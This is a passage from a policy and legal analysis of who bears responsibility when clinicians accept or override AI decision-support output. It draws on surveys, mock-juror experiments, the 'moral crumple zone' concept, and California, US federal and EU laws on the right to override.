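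Black Book Research has different interests from the union. Its *Nurses Week Report* (2026) lists hospital leaders, software vendors and AI documentation companies among its intended readers, and the firm may benefit from drawing attention to problems they want to solve. Even with a random sample of 202 nurses, the 38% would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The two surveys also cannot show a trend since 2023, because NNU asked what nurses were allowed to do and Black Book asked what they felt safe doing.

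### Surveys by people with less at stake

Academic surveys suggest that worry about blame is widespread and covers both following AI and overriding it. In *Community Health Nurses' Knowledge and Perceptions of AI in Canada*, 77.7% of 202 nurses were concerned about their accountability if AI gave a wrong recommendation, and 73.8% were concerned about it if they dismissed a correct one. A nurse with both worries has no obviously safe choice when she disagrees with the software.

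*Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* reports a survey of 239 nurses at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania. It groups them into those who tended to trust AI too much (27%), those with balanced trust (41%) and those who resisted it (32%). The resistant nurses had the strongest intention to override alerts but the weakest sense that they could speak up in their team without being punished. This complicates the idea that nurses override only when they feel safe. Nurses who cannot discuss their doubts may dismiss alerts quietly. However, the survey measured everything at one time, so it cannot establish cause, and it recorded intentions rather than actual overrides.

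The largest recent survey of doctors is the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, with 1,692 respondents. Its published results do not cover overriding, but they do show that doctors care about liability. When 1,419 of the respondents ranked seven regulatory actions that would increase their trust in AI, clear liability frameworks ranked highest on average, and 31% put them first. Only 17% of respondents used AI to assist with diagnosis, so many were probably thinking about a dispute they had not yet faced at work.

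A doctor interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a study of psychiatric care, asked, "how do we defend that in court if something goes wrong?" Others worried about what would happen if their own assessment differed from a tool's recommendation.

Radiologists, by contrast, can sound very ready to disagree with software. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists who read scans remotely with software that looks for bleeding in the brain. Half trusted the software when it agreed with them, but only two trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression.

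Such answers are a poor guide to behaviour. In the mammogram experiment described earlier, even very experienced radiologists often gave the wrong rating after a wrong suggestion. People can be influenced by advice they say they distrust, and they can obey an alert once and remember it as a rule. A hospital would need to compare nurses' answers with its alert logs and disciplinary records to learn whether they are free to override.

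### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people can protect machines the way a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. After an accident, the nearest operator bears the moral and legal responsibility for a system that he or she barely controlled. This protects the system and draws attention away from the people who designed and managed it, even if nobody intends that result.

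Three Mile Island is one of Elish's main examples. Less than two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it primarily on human error in a front-page headline. An Associated Press report on the regulator's findings opened with the operators' mistakes and mentioned only at the end that control rooms are often poorly designed. Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver's job was to monitor the car and take over in an emergency, which is the kind of task Bainbridge thought people do badly. After the crash, the driver faced possible criminal charges.

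Bonnie Castillo, the executive director of National Nurses United, told the US Senate that AI companies and hospitals regularly claim that clinicians are liable for any harm because they have the right to override the software, while limiting their ability to understand it (*Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, 2023). She still wants the law to guarantee the right to override, along with a right to bargain over how hospitals use AI. *Who's really in the loop?*, a paper in *The Lancet*, argues that human oversight of medical AI provides more reassurance than protection and hides the institution's share of responsibility.

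The concept of a moral crumple zone doesn't include a way to measure how much control an operator had. Blame is misplaced only if the operator could not reasonably have done better, and people disagree about that even after long investigations, as they did over the Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crash. Elish accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse. A careless operator could also claim to be a moral crumple zone. A few famous accidents, studied largely through news coverage, cannot show how often the nearest person takes the blame.

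Evidence also suggests that the public blames institutions. In *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, people held the hospital more responsible when AI was involved than when a doctor had acted alone, and said they would be more likely to complain or take legal action. Medtech Insight's *Who is Responsible For AI Gone Wrong?* reports a survey of more than 1,000 endoscopy patients, most of whom held both the hospital and the endoscopist responsible for mistakes made by AI devices.

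These findings contradict a simple version of the theory, in which the clinician takes all the blame. But people can blame the hospital more without blaming the doctor less. Reactions against hospitals were also weaker when the doctor had worked interactively with the AI. Keeping a doctor involved may therefore give hospitals some protection, as Elish's theory would predict, although it is not clear that the blame moved to the doctor.

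### Mock jurors and the chemotherapy dose

Researchers can measure blame more directly by asking members of the public to judge an invented malpractice case and varying the AI's recommendation. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment of this kind, run in March 2020 with about 2,000 American adults. Each person read about a doctor choosing a dose of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer. An approved AI system recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed in every version.

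Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. A higher rating means a lower risk of liability.

| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.77 | 4.55 |
| Nonstandard | 5.09 | 3.87 |

Disagreeing with the AI lowered the rating more than departing from standard care did. The rating was 1.22 points lower when the AI had advised against the dose the doctor gave, whether or not that dose was standard. Giving the nonstandard dose lowered it by 0.68 points, whatever the AI had advised.

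The patient was always harmed, so the doctor had either accepted wrong advice or rejected correct advice. Participants judged accepting wrong advice the more reasonable mistake. Legal scholars had warned that doctors would increase their legal risk by following unusual AI recommendations, but these ratings suggest that rejecting such recommendations may not make them safer.

A third of the participants failed comprehension questions about the case, and more dropped out of some versions than others. Tobia and colleagues found the same pattern when they included everyone. But the study measured average ratings, not the share of people who would find the doctor liable, and it had no version in which the doctor worked without AI.

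### Mock jurors and the missed brain bleed

Michael Bernstein and colleagues filled both gaps in 2025. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes their experiment with more than 1,300 members of the public. The invented cases concerned a radiologist who missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain or an abnormality in a patient's chest. 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025) gives the shares who sided with the patient's side against the radiologist:

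| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist worked without AI | 56.3% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it, and participants learned how often the AI's all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it, but the radiologist disagreed | 72.9% | 78.7% |

A radiologist who rejected a correct AI finding lost the case about 15 to 17 percentage points more often than one who had no AI. A radiologist who made the same mistake as the AI did not lose significantly less often than one who worked alone. In these cases, using AI could hurt the radiologist's defence and did not clearly help it, unless the jurors knew the AI's error rate.

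The radiologist who rejected the finding does not fit the crumple zone well, because that radiologist had full control over the reading. The case in which the radiologist and the software both missed the bleed fits better, since participants held the radiologist liable about as often as when there was no software. They decided only whether the radiologist was liable, so the experiment cannot show how they would have divided blame among the radiologist, the hospital and the software company.

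Real verdicts may differ from these figures. Real jurors hear experts from both sides and deliberate together, and most malpractice claims settle before reaching a jury, though Tobia and colleagues point out that the likely verdict still affects a settlement. The differences between versions are probably more reliable than the percentages, but expert testimony could shrink those differences, for example if a witness explained that the software flags many healthy patients.

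### What it costs to disagree

A clinician's legal risk depends on how likely a decision is to harm the patient, as well as on how jurors would judge it afterwards. Suppose the brain-bleed figures applied generally, so that a clinician would lose 50% of cases after accepting wrong advice and 73% after rejecting right advice. The following examples are invented:

| | Chance of harm | Chance of harm and a lost case |
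|---|---|---|
| Accept the advice | 10% | 5.0% |
| Reject it, with mild doubts | 8% | 5.8% |
| Reject it, with strong evidence against it | 5% | 3.6% |

A clinician with mild doubts about the advice would serve the patient better by rejecting it but would take on more legal risk. Rejecting the advice reduces that risk only if it cuts the chance of harm by more than about 31%. The legal incentive to accept the advice therefore matters most in close cases, and a clinician with strong evidence that the software is wrong should still override it, even if they care only about their own legal risk.

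The calculation leaves out the chance that a patient sues at all, and a rejected alert may increase that chance. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some hospitals keep the AI's findings permanently with the images, where a patient's lawyer could find them. The calculation also treats all harms as equal, but accepting a false alarm on a scan usually leads to another test, and few patients sue over that.

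Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, argues that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI because "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". Unnecessary tests then cause patients anxiety and discomfort, though the extra caution could also save some lives.

### Error rates, second readings and written reasons

Telling jurors how often the software is wrong seems to reduce the penalty. In the brain-bleed case, 50% of participants sided against a radiologist who had missed the same bleed as the AI. That fell to 34% when participants were told the AI's false omission rate, which is the share of scans it clears that do contain a bleed. Bernstein thinks people tend to imagine that AI gets everything right, and says they have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict it once they know it makes errors.

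When a clinician rejects an alert, the relevant number is the share of alerts that are false. A nurse who dismissed an alert from the newer Epic model could point out that most of the patients it flags do not develop sepsis. But disclosure also helps clinicians who trusted the software when it found nothing. If jurors readily excuse that mistake, radiologists have less reason to check scans the software has cleared carefully, and those are the scans where omission errors happen.

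How a radiologist works may also matter. In a 2026 experiment by the same group, 282 people read about a radiologist who rejected a correct AI warning of a brain bleed. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug, which made the bleeding worse, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). One group read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after the AI flagged it, and the other read that the radiologist had looked both before and after seeing the AI's result.

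In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, participants sided against the radiologist 106 times out of 142 (74.7%) after one reading and 74 out of 140 (52.9%) after two. With samples of this size, the true difference could be from about 11 to 33 percentage points. The lower figure is close to the 56% for a radiologist without AI in the earlier experiment, which used the same case, so a second reading might remove most of the extra blame for disagreeing with the AI.

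Participants may have blamed the radiologist less because of the extra effort, or because the radiologist formed an opinion before seeing the AI's. The experiment changed both together, so it can't show which mattered. It also measured blame, not accuracy, and the radiologist in the story missed the bleed both times. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes that such workflow changes have drawbacks. A hospital that bought the software to save radiologists' time would lose some of that saving.

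Written reasons are cheaper but less well supported by evidence. Bernstein and the law professor Brian Sheppard stressed careful documentation in an interview with AJMC (2026), but none of these three juror experiments tested it. A specific note, such as "dialysis patient, fluids unsafe", might persuade jurors that the clinician had considered the alert. A stock reason, such as the Alabama prescribers' "Interaction noted, will take precautions", could do the opposite, because a lawyer could ask what the precautions were. Researchers could test this by giving mock jurors the same case with a specific reason, a stock reason or none.

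### Does responsibility make doctors more careful?

One argument for holding clinicians responsible is that it should make them check the software more carefully. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested this with 96 doctors in China. Each doctor diagnosed ten written cases, saw the diagnoses of the language model GPT-5.2, and could then revise their own where the two differed. Liu and Wu randomly assigned the doctors to four groups of 24 and gave each group a different statement about who was responsible for the result.

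| Statement about responsibility | Correct final diagnoses |
|---|---|
| None | 59.2% |
| The doctor is fully responsible | 59.6% |
| The doctor and the AI's developers share responsibility equally | 49.6% |
| Reminders of responsibility appear when the doctor and the AI disagree | 71.7% |

Full responsibility made almost no difference. The lower score with equal responsibility could be due to chance, but the 12.5-point gain from reminders at moments of disagreement was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). Doctors who received those reminders also changed their diagnoses more often than doctors who received no statement, so the gain did not come from sticking more firmly to their first answers.

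The statements had no legal force, and a real lawsuit would focus a doctor's attention more than a sentence on a screen. The groups were small, and each doctor saw only ten cases. Liu and Wu warn that alert fatigue could weaken the reminders over time, since a reminder at every disagreement adds to the alerts doctors see.

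## How the law assigns responsibility for accepting or rejecting the output

When wrong advice from software contributes to an injury, the patient may sue the clinician who followed the advice, the hospital that installed the software or the company that built it, and each may blame the others. The outcome depends partly on whether someone could have rejected the output and had a fair chance of seeing that it was wrong.

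### Negligence when a clinician can say no

Most claims against clinicians and hospitals rest on negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. In California, people are generally responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care or skill (Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 316 (Krell)*, 2025). Clinicians must meet the standard of care, roughly what a reasonably careful member of the same profession would do in the same circumstances.

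This standard applies whether the clinician accepted or rejected the output. A doctor who followed a wrong recommendation was not necessarily negligent, because a careful colleague might have followed it too. A nurse who rejected a correct alert was not necessarily negligent either, if the patient's condition gave her good reason. A careful clinician would consider the output along with the other circumstances, and should give it more weight if the software has proved accurate on similar patients.

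A hospital can itself be negligent, for example if it never tests the software on its own patients or ignores staff who report that the software is failing. It is also usually liable for its employees' negligence, so it seldom escapes liability by blaming a nurse it employs. But many doctors in American hospitals are not employees, and a software company does not employ the clinicians who use its product at the bedside. In these cases, the hospital and the software company have more to gain by arguing that the clinician alone caused the harm.

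That argument usually fails if the defendant's own negligence also contributed to the harm. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation*, a standard jury instruction, cites a ruling that a defendant cannot avoid responsibility just because someone else was also a substantial factor in the harm. But the defendant's conduct does not count as a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. If a doctor had already decided on a fatal dose before the software recommended it, the recommendation may have had no effect on the outcome.

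### The superseding-cause defence

A defendant can escape liability by proving that someone else's later conduct was a superseding cause, one that breaks the chain of responsibility between the defendant's negligence and the harm. A software company might argue that its wrong recommendation would have hurt nobody if the doctor had overridden it, as any competent doctor would have done.

The defence is hard to prove. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* (2025), the defendant must show that the other person acted later, and that a reasonable person would consider the conduct highly unusual or extraordinary. The defendant must also have had no reason to expect it, and the harm must differ in kind from what the defendant's own conduct could be expected to cause. Ordinary carelessness by the other person is not enough if it was a normal response to a situation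 the defendant created, according to the legal research company Alexi's *What is the test for a superseding cause?*

Research on automation bias makes the defence even harder. In the mammogram experiment, even very experienced radiologists often gave the wrong rating after a wrong suggestion, so a company could hardly call the same mistake at work extraordinary or say it had no reason to expect it. The defence would be stronger if the error were absurd and the doctor had plenty of time to notice it. But in the San Francisco overdose, a doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse all let an absurd dose pass.

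Comparative fault is a weaker argument than superseding cause, but it is often more useful to a defendant. The defendant asks the jury to assign most of the responsibility to somebody else, rather than denying all of it. Suppose a jury finds a software company 30% at fault and a doctor 70% at fault for an injury that caused $600,000 in pain and suffering. In California, each defendant pays only its own share of such losses, so the company would owe $180,000. If the doctor's failure to override were a superseding cause, the company would owe nothing. For financial losses such as medical bills, the patient can usually collect the full amount from either defendant under comparative fault, which matters when one of them cannot pay.

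No reported decision seems to have settled how the superseding-cause defence applies to a clinician who fails to override AI. In the nearest case in the legislative record, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, in 2022 that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and that Moffatt should have followed a link to the correct policy. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected both arguments and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

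The second argument resembles the claim that a clinician should have checked the output. But checking is part of a doctor's job, while Moffatt was a customer with no duty to verify what the airline told him. A Canadian small claims ruling also does not bind California courts.

### AB 2575, the bill that would have barred the defence

A 2025 California law, AB 316, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law was a precaution, since the Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with that argument. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, according to a later analysis for the California Legislature.

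In 2026 Assemblymember Liz Ortega proposed a bill, AB 2575, that would have stopped developers and hospitals from arguing that a health worker's failure to override a decision support system was a superseding cause. It would also have prohibited employers from punishing staff for overriding such a system or relying on it.

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), still let defendants argue comparative fault and point to warnings and disclaimers they had given the hospital. In the earlier example, the company could still have tried to persuade the jury that the doctor was 70% or even 95% at fault. The bar did not cover malpractice suits against individual licensed clinicians. The superseding-cause defence would probably fail in most cases anyway, so the bill's main effect might have been to save patients the cost of fighting it and to deny companies a bargaining point in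 settlements.

The California Nurses Association, the state affiliate of National Nurses United (NNU), sponsored the bill with California's labour federation. In NNU's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*, the association's president, Sandy Reding, called nurses "the last line of defense" for patients and accused employers of wanting machines to overrule them. The bill responds to the "moral crumple zone" complaint. Ortega argued that health workers face pressure to defer to unreliable systems and then take the blame when the advice fails, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026).

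*AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026), by California Assembly staff, cites the experiment with respiratory failure vignettes, in which a biased model made clinicians less accurate, and concludes that having a clinician oversee a poor system does not solve its problems. The experiment supports the first part of the bill, which keeps developers responsible for their systems' advice, better than the second, which strengthens clinicians' right to override it. If clinicians often accept wrong advice even when they are free to reject it, there is less reason to expect a stronger right to override to protect patients.

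Hospitals opposed the bill, as did the California Medical Association and the state's associations of radiologists and pathologists. Their coalition argued in the California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026) that the bill would give health workers "unrestrained authority" to override software without review. A hospital that disciplined a nurse for wrongly dismissing an alert could then face a retaliation claim, and might stop using the software to avoid the risk.

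The coalition's letter overstated this danger, at least for the version of the bill that passed two weeks later. That version protected staff only from punishment "based solely on" overriding a system's output or relying on it. Staff still had to meet the standard of care, and licensing boards and courts kept their powers. The letter also objected to requirements to disclose how each system worked, which lawmakers removed before the final vote. But a hospital with a sound reason for disciplining a nurse would still have had to defend the decision before the state's Labor Commissioner.

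The word "solely" came from a compromise in April. An earlier version protected any override that the worker judged appropriate for the patient. A committee of the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), which licenses therapists and social workers, worried that this might shield staff from all professional accountability. The amendment addressed that concern but left staff with little protection. For example, a manager might discipline a nurse who overrode a sepsis alert and had also been late twice that month. If the lateness played any real part in the decision, the override was not the sole reason.

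Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), he considered the "solely based on" test impractical and said that the Labor Commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge clinical standards of care. He praised the bill's aims and urged lawmakers to return to the subject.

His second reason raises a real difficulty. The bill did not require the commissioner to decide whether a nurse had met the standard of care, and was meant to leave that question to courts and licensing boards. But if a hospital said it had disciplined a nurse for careless treatment, and the nurse said the override was the only reason, the commissioner could hardly choose between them without forming some view of the treatment. A revised bill could have a nursing or medical board advise the commissioner on the treatment.

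Both of these reasons concern the protection for staff, so neither justifies keeping the superseding-cause defence. Lawmakers could propose barring that defence in a separate bill.

### What AB 1979 protects

On the same day, Newsom signed Assemblymember Mia Bonta's AB 1979. From 1 January 2027, it will require health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" when a decision support system informs a patient's care, according to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026).

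The wording is weaker than in the April draft, which required hospitals to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on the software's output and that a professional exercised independent judgement when approving it (Medical Board of California, *Legislative Analysis*, 2026). The California Hospital Association objected that the duty was unenforceable because it made hospitals answerable for what happens in a clinician's mind. After the amendments, the association moved from opposition to neutrality, according to its *Bill Tracker*.

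The objection had some merit, since a hospital cannot observe whether a doctor has thought about a recommendation. But the new wording protects only the ability to use judgement, and a doctor who approves every output unread may still have that ability. Holland & Knight summarise the law as requiring steps to ensure that a provider "exercises" independent judgement, which is more than the text requires.

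Much will depend on what courts and regulators count as reasonable steps. A narrow reading would require only a button that rejects the recommendation and a policy that allows staff to press it. A broader reading would also require that staff have enough time to check the recommendation and can see the information behind it. The five accidents described earlier suggest that the broader reading would protect patients better, because in each one people had the formal power to prevent the harm but could not readily use it.

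The law may also exclude some systems that leave clinicians the least choice. It covers only artificial intelligence, which it defines as a system that can infer from its input how to generate outputs. A sepsis model that learned from patient records clearly meets this definition. The Philadelphia block on warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole might not meet it because the block followed a fixed rule, even though it restricted doctors far more than a sepsis score does.

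Enforcement is uneven too. The Medical Board can act against a physician who breaks the law, and a licensing board can seek a court order where a violation amounts to practising without a licence. A nurse whose manager forbids overrides gets no new way to complain under the law, because that right was in AB 2575. Melissa Beebe, the cancer nurse who believed she could be disciplined for ignoring a sepsis alert, would have a stronger argument under AB 1979 that the hospital should have left her free to decide. AB 2575 went further, stating that a nurse had no duty to follow a policy requiring her to accept the software's output.

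Another new law, SB 947, may fill part of the gap. From July 2027, it will prevent employers from disciplining or dismissing workers based on software output alone, according to Holland & Knight. A person will have to support the decision with other evidence. If a hospital's software flagged a nurse for overriding too many alerts, a manager would need to look into those overrides before disciplining or dismissing her. The law would not help a nurse if her manager disapproved of an override without relying on software output.

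### The federal Right to Override Act

Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced a broader bill, the *Right to Override Act* (2025), in the U.S. Senate on 9 October 2025. The Senate referred it to its health committee, and it has not become law. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

The bill defines overriding an output as "making a decision contrary to such output". Employers would have to let health professionals do this in good time whenever the professionals judged it appropriate for the patient. Employers could not punish a professional "because" of an override. That wording avoids the problem with "solely". Fines could reach $76,987 for a violation and $769,870 for a repeated one. Employers would also have to train staff in when and how to override, and set up a committee on the software with at least as many ordinary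 staff as managers.

The bill's definition of an override suits a clear recommendation, such as advice to give a drug, but is harder to apply when clinicians follow only part of the advice, as they often did in the Nairobi trial of AI Consult. If a doctor orders the recommended blood test but continues an antibiotic the software advised stopping, it is unclear whether she has overridden the advice. The definition also seems to leave out errors of omission. If the software shows no alert for a patient who needs one, a nurse who calls a doctor anyway has not contradicted any output, so the bill might not protect her.

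Unlike AB 1979, the federal bill covers software based on clinical guidelines as well as software that learns from data, so it would probably apply to fixed drug rules, including hard stops. A hospital that made doctors wait for a pharmacist's permission to override a hard stop might not be letting them override it "in a timely manner". The timeliness requirement would have helped the Philadelphia patients whose treatment was late, but it could also weaken a sensible block, such as one on giving isotretinoin to a pregnant woman.

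Another provision would prohibit employers from sharing data on how often an identifiable professional overrides the software, except in legal proceedings or when explaining a decision to a patient. This should reassure the nurses who told Black Book Research that managers used AI data in performance reviews. But depending on what counts as sharing, the bill could also prohibit the kind of coaching used at Penda's clinics in Nairobi, where managers showed clinicians how their responses to warnings compared with their colleagues'. Employers could still review how well the software performed.

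### When the US regulator leaves the check to the clinician

American law also determines which software to regulate partly by whether clinicians can review its recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including many kinds of software. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision support software is not a device if it meets several conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart recordings, and it must offer recommendations to a health professional. The professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

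A program that recommends an antibiotic could qualify if it shows the patient's infection, the relevant test results and the guideline it applied. Software that marks a possible cancer on a mammogram cannot qualify because it analyses an image.

The condition assumes that a clinician who can check the basis for the software's advice will do so. The experiments described earlier give reason to doubt this, even when the software explains its advice. Software can therefore be exempt from FDA review because a doctor could catch its errors, even if busy doctors would rarely catch them.

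In its 2022 guidance on decision support software, the FDA treated automation bias as more likely when software gives a single answer or when the user has little time. Such software was more likely to count as a device. The agency relaxed this approach in January 2026. Its revised guidance says that it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

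The change has a practical justification, because software would otherwise have to list inferior treatments merely to avoid regulation when guidelines support only one. The experiment on explanation formats for radiologists also showed that a list does not guarantee careful thought. But the developer may be wrong that only one option is appropriate, and a doctor who sees a single answer is not shown what else to consider.

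A better test of the condition would measure whether clinicians actually review the basis for a recommendation. A developer could have doctors work through a set of cases under realistic time pressure, include some wrong recommendations, and report how many of those the doctors rejected.

### European rules on oversight and defective products

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, decide not to use it, override it and stop the system. Those people must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. Under Article 26, organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary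 competence, training, authority and support.

These rules go further than AB 1979 in one respect, because they cover authority and support, which affect whether a person can use a power as well as whether they have it. But awareness of automation bias may not prevent it, since deliberate errors in the AI's advice lowered the scores of the doctors in Pakistan despite their training in AI. A provider could meet Article 14 with a warning and a training module, so the article's effect will depend on whether regulators ask for evidence that overseers catch mistakes.

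These duties do not yet apply to hospitals. The AI Act originally set August 2027 as the start date for AI in medical devices, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it by up to a year.

The new Product Liability Directive deals with compensation. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. Courts can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right.

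The directive also largely settles the question that AB 2575 raised in California. If a defect and someone else's act or omission together cause the damage, the manufacturer's liability to the injured person is not reduced. A patient could therefore recover the full amount from the maker of defective software even if a careful doctor would have overridden it. The maker might then seek a contribution from the doctor or hospital under national law. In the earlier example, the Californian company could limit its share of the damages for pain and suffering to 30%, while a European manufacturer could not reduce what it owed the patient in this way.

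The patient must still prove that the software was defective, or have a court presume it, and one wrong prediction may not be enough. A sepsis model that is wrong about most of the patients it flags may be working as its maker described. The directive covers manufacturers and others in the supply chain, so a claim that a hospital gave its staff too little time to check the output would depend on national negligence law.

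For industrial equipment, the Machinery Regulation will replace an older directive on 20 January 2027. It requires most machines to have an emergency stop, and safety functions must keep working when a fault occurs. If a safety function relies on machine learning that continues to change its behaviour, an independent body must assess that function before sale. These rules rely more on the machine's design than on the operator's judgement, which suits hazards that give people only a second or two to react.

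### Who answers when nobody can reject the output in time

Some medical software gives a result without a clinician reviewing it. The best-known example, now called LumineticsCore, photographs the back of the eye and reports whether a person with diabetes has signs of retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. The FDA authorised it in 2018 for use in clinics without an eye specialist. Its maker, Digital Diagnostics, has said it accepts liability for the device's diagnoses and carries malpractice insurance.

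This arrangement puts responsibility on the party best able to improve the software, and a nurse who only takes the photographs has no diagnosis to override. But the company made the commitment voluntarily, and no reported court decision seems to address how far it extends, for example when a clinic takes a poor photograph or fails to refer a patient with a positive result.

Utah has tried a similar approach with medicines. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic renews some prescriptions for long-term conditions. Under the plan, doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, after which the software can renew prescriptions in that class without a doctor approving each one. The company obtained malpractice insurance covering the software.

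The initial review could catch common faults but would probably miss rare ones. If the software wrongly renewed 1% of prescriptions and doctors recognised every mistake, they would have about a 92% chance of finding at least one in 250 prescriptions. If it wrongly renewed one in 1,000, that chance would be about 22%. A rare error could still harm many patients once the software handled hundreds of thousands of renewals, so the pilot would also need to follow patients afterwards.

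California has done the opposite. AB 1979 prohibits health facilities and doctors' offices from using AI to "independently perform" any clinical function that the law reserves for licensed professionals. A California clinic probably could not let software renew prescriptions, as Utah allows, and the rule may also raise doubts about devices that diagnose eye disease without a doctor. The rule would keep a person answerable for each decision, but a patient who cannot see an eye specialist might be better off with an unreviewed diagnosis than with none.

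Other states have different rules. The National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* reports that Nevada prohibits AI providers from offering mental health chatbots, while Utah allows these chatbots if they disclose that they are AI.

In industry, automatic safety functions often act before anyone can intervene. If a train's automatic brake fails, a claim would usually start with the manufacturer if the cause was a design fault, or with the operating company if nobody maintained the brake. In most American states, injured workers receive compensation through their employer's insurance without proving fault, but generally cannot sue the employer for negligence. The equipment maker is then the obvious one to sue, and it may argue that the worker or a colleague bypassed the safety function.

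The mining deaths show why that reply may fail. Where bypassing is as routine as it was at the West Virginia mine, a manufacturer that knows about it can hardly call it extraordinary. The jury might still assign much of the fault to the worker or the mine, especially if a foreman saw the practice and let it continue.

In 2021 Boeing admitted liability for compensatory damages in American lawsuits over the Ethiopian Airlines crash, giving up the chance to blame the pilots in court. This left juries to decide how much it owed the families. The courts therefore did not have to decide whether the crew's actions relieved Boeing of responsibility, given that the pilots had a cut-off switch but very little time to act.

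### Is a signature on many outputs a form of control?

Hospitals can comply with many rules on human oversight by having a clinician approve each output. Suppose a doctor has an hour to approve 300 recommendations, or 12 seconds each. If she approves them all, patients receive the care the software recommended, including its errors, but every decision is now recorded under her name.

Requiring more signatures could make matters worse by leaving less time for each. On 30 September, Newsom vetoed another bill, SB 903, which would have required licensed professionals to approve treatment plans and certain other AI outputs in psychotherapy. He objected that its scope was too broad. According to the National Law Review, opponents had complained that clinicians would constantly have to sign off on even routine AI activity.

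A signature can still be useful because it identifies someone who can explain the decision to the patient. A doctor who expects to answer for mistakes may also demand more time or refuse to work with poor software. The experiment with doctors in China gives little sign that responsibility alone improves judgement, but those doctors could not change the software or their workload.

Negligence law can take account of a doctor's working conditions. The doctor with 12 seconds for each decision may have fallen below the standard of care by signing what she had not read, but the hospital that set the pace could have foreseen that she would miss errors. A patient could argue that both were negligent, and the hospital would struggle to argue that her failure was a superseding cause.

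A court would need evidence of whether the doctor could have caught the error. The time she spent on each output, the instructions she received and the information on her screen would all help. A hospital could gather stronger evidence in advance by planting known errors among the outputs in a test system and counting how many errors and how many correct outputs the reviewers reject. If they approved nearly all the planted errors, the hospital would have trouble claiming that their approval protected patients.
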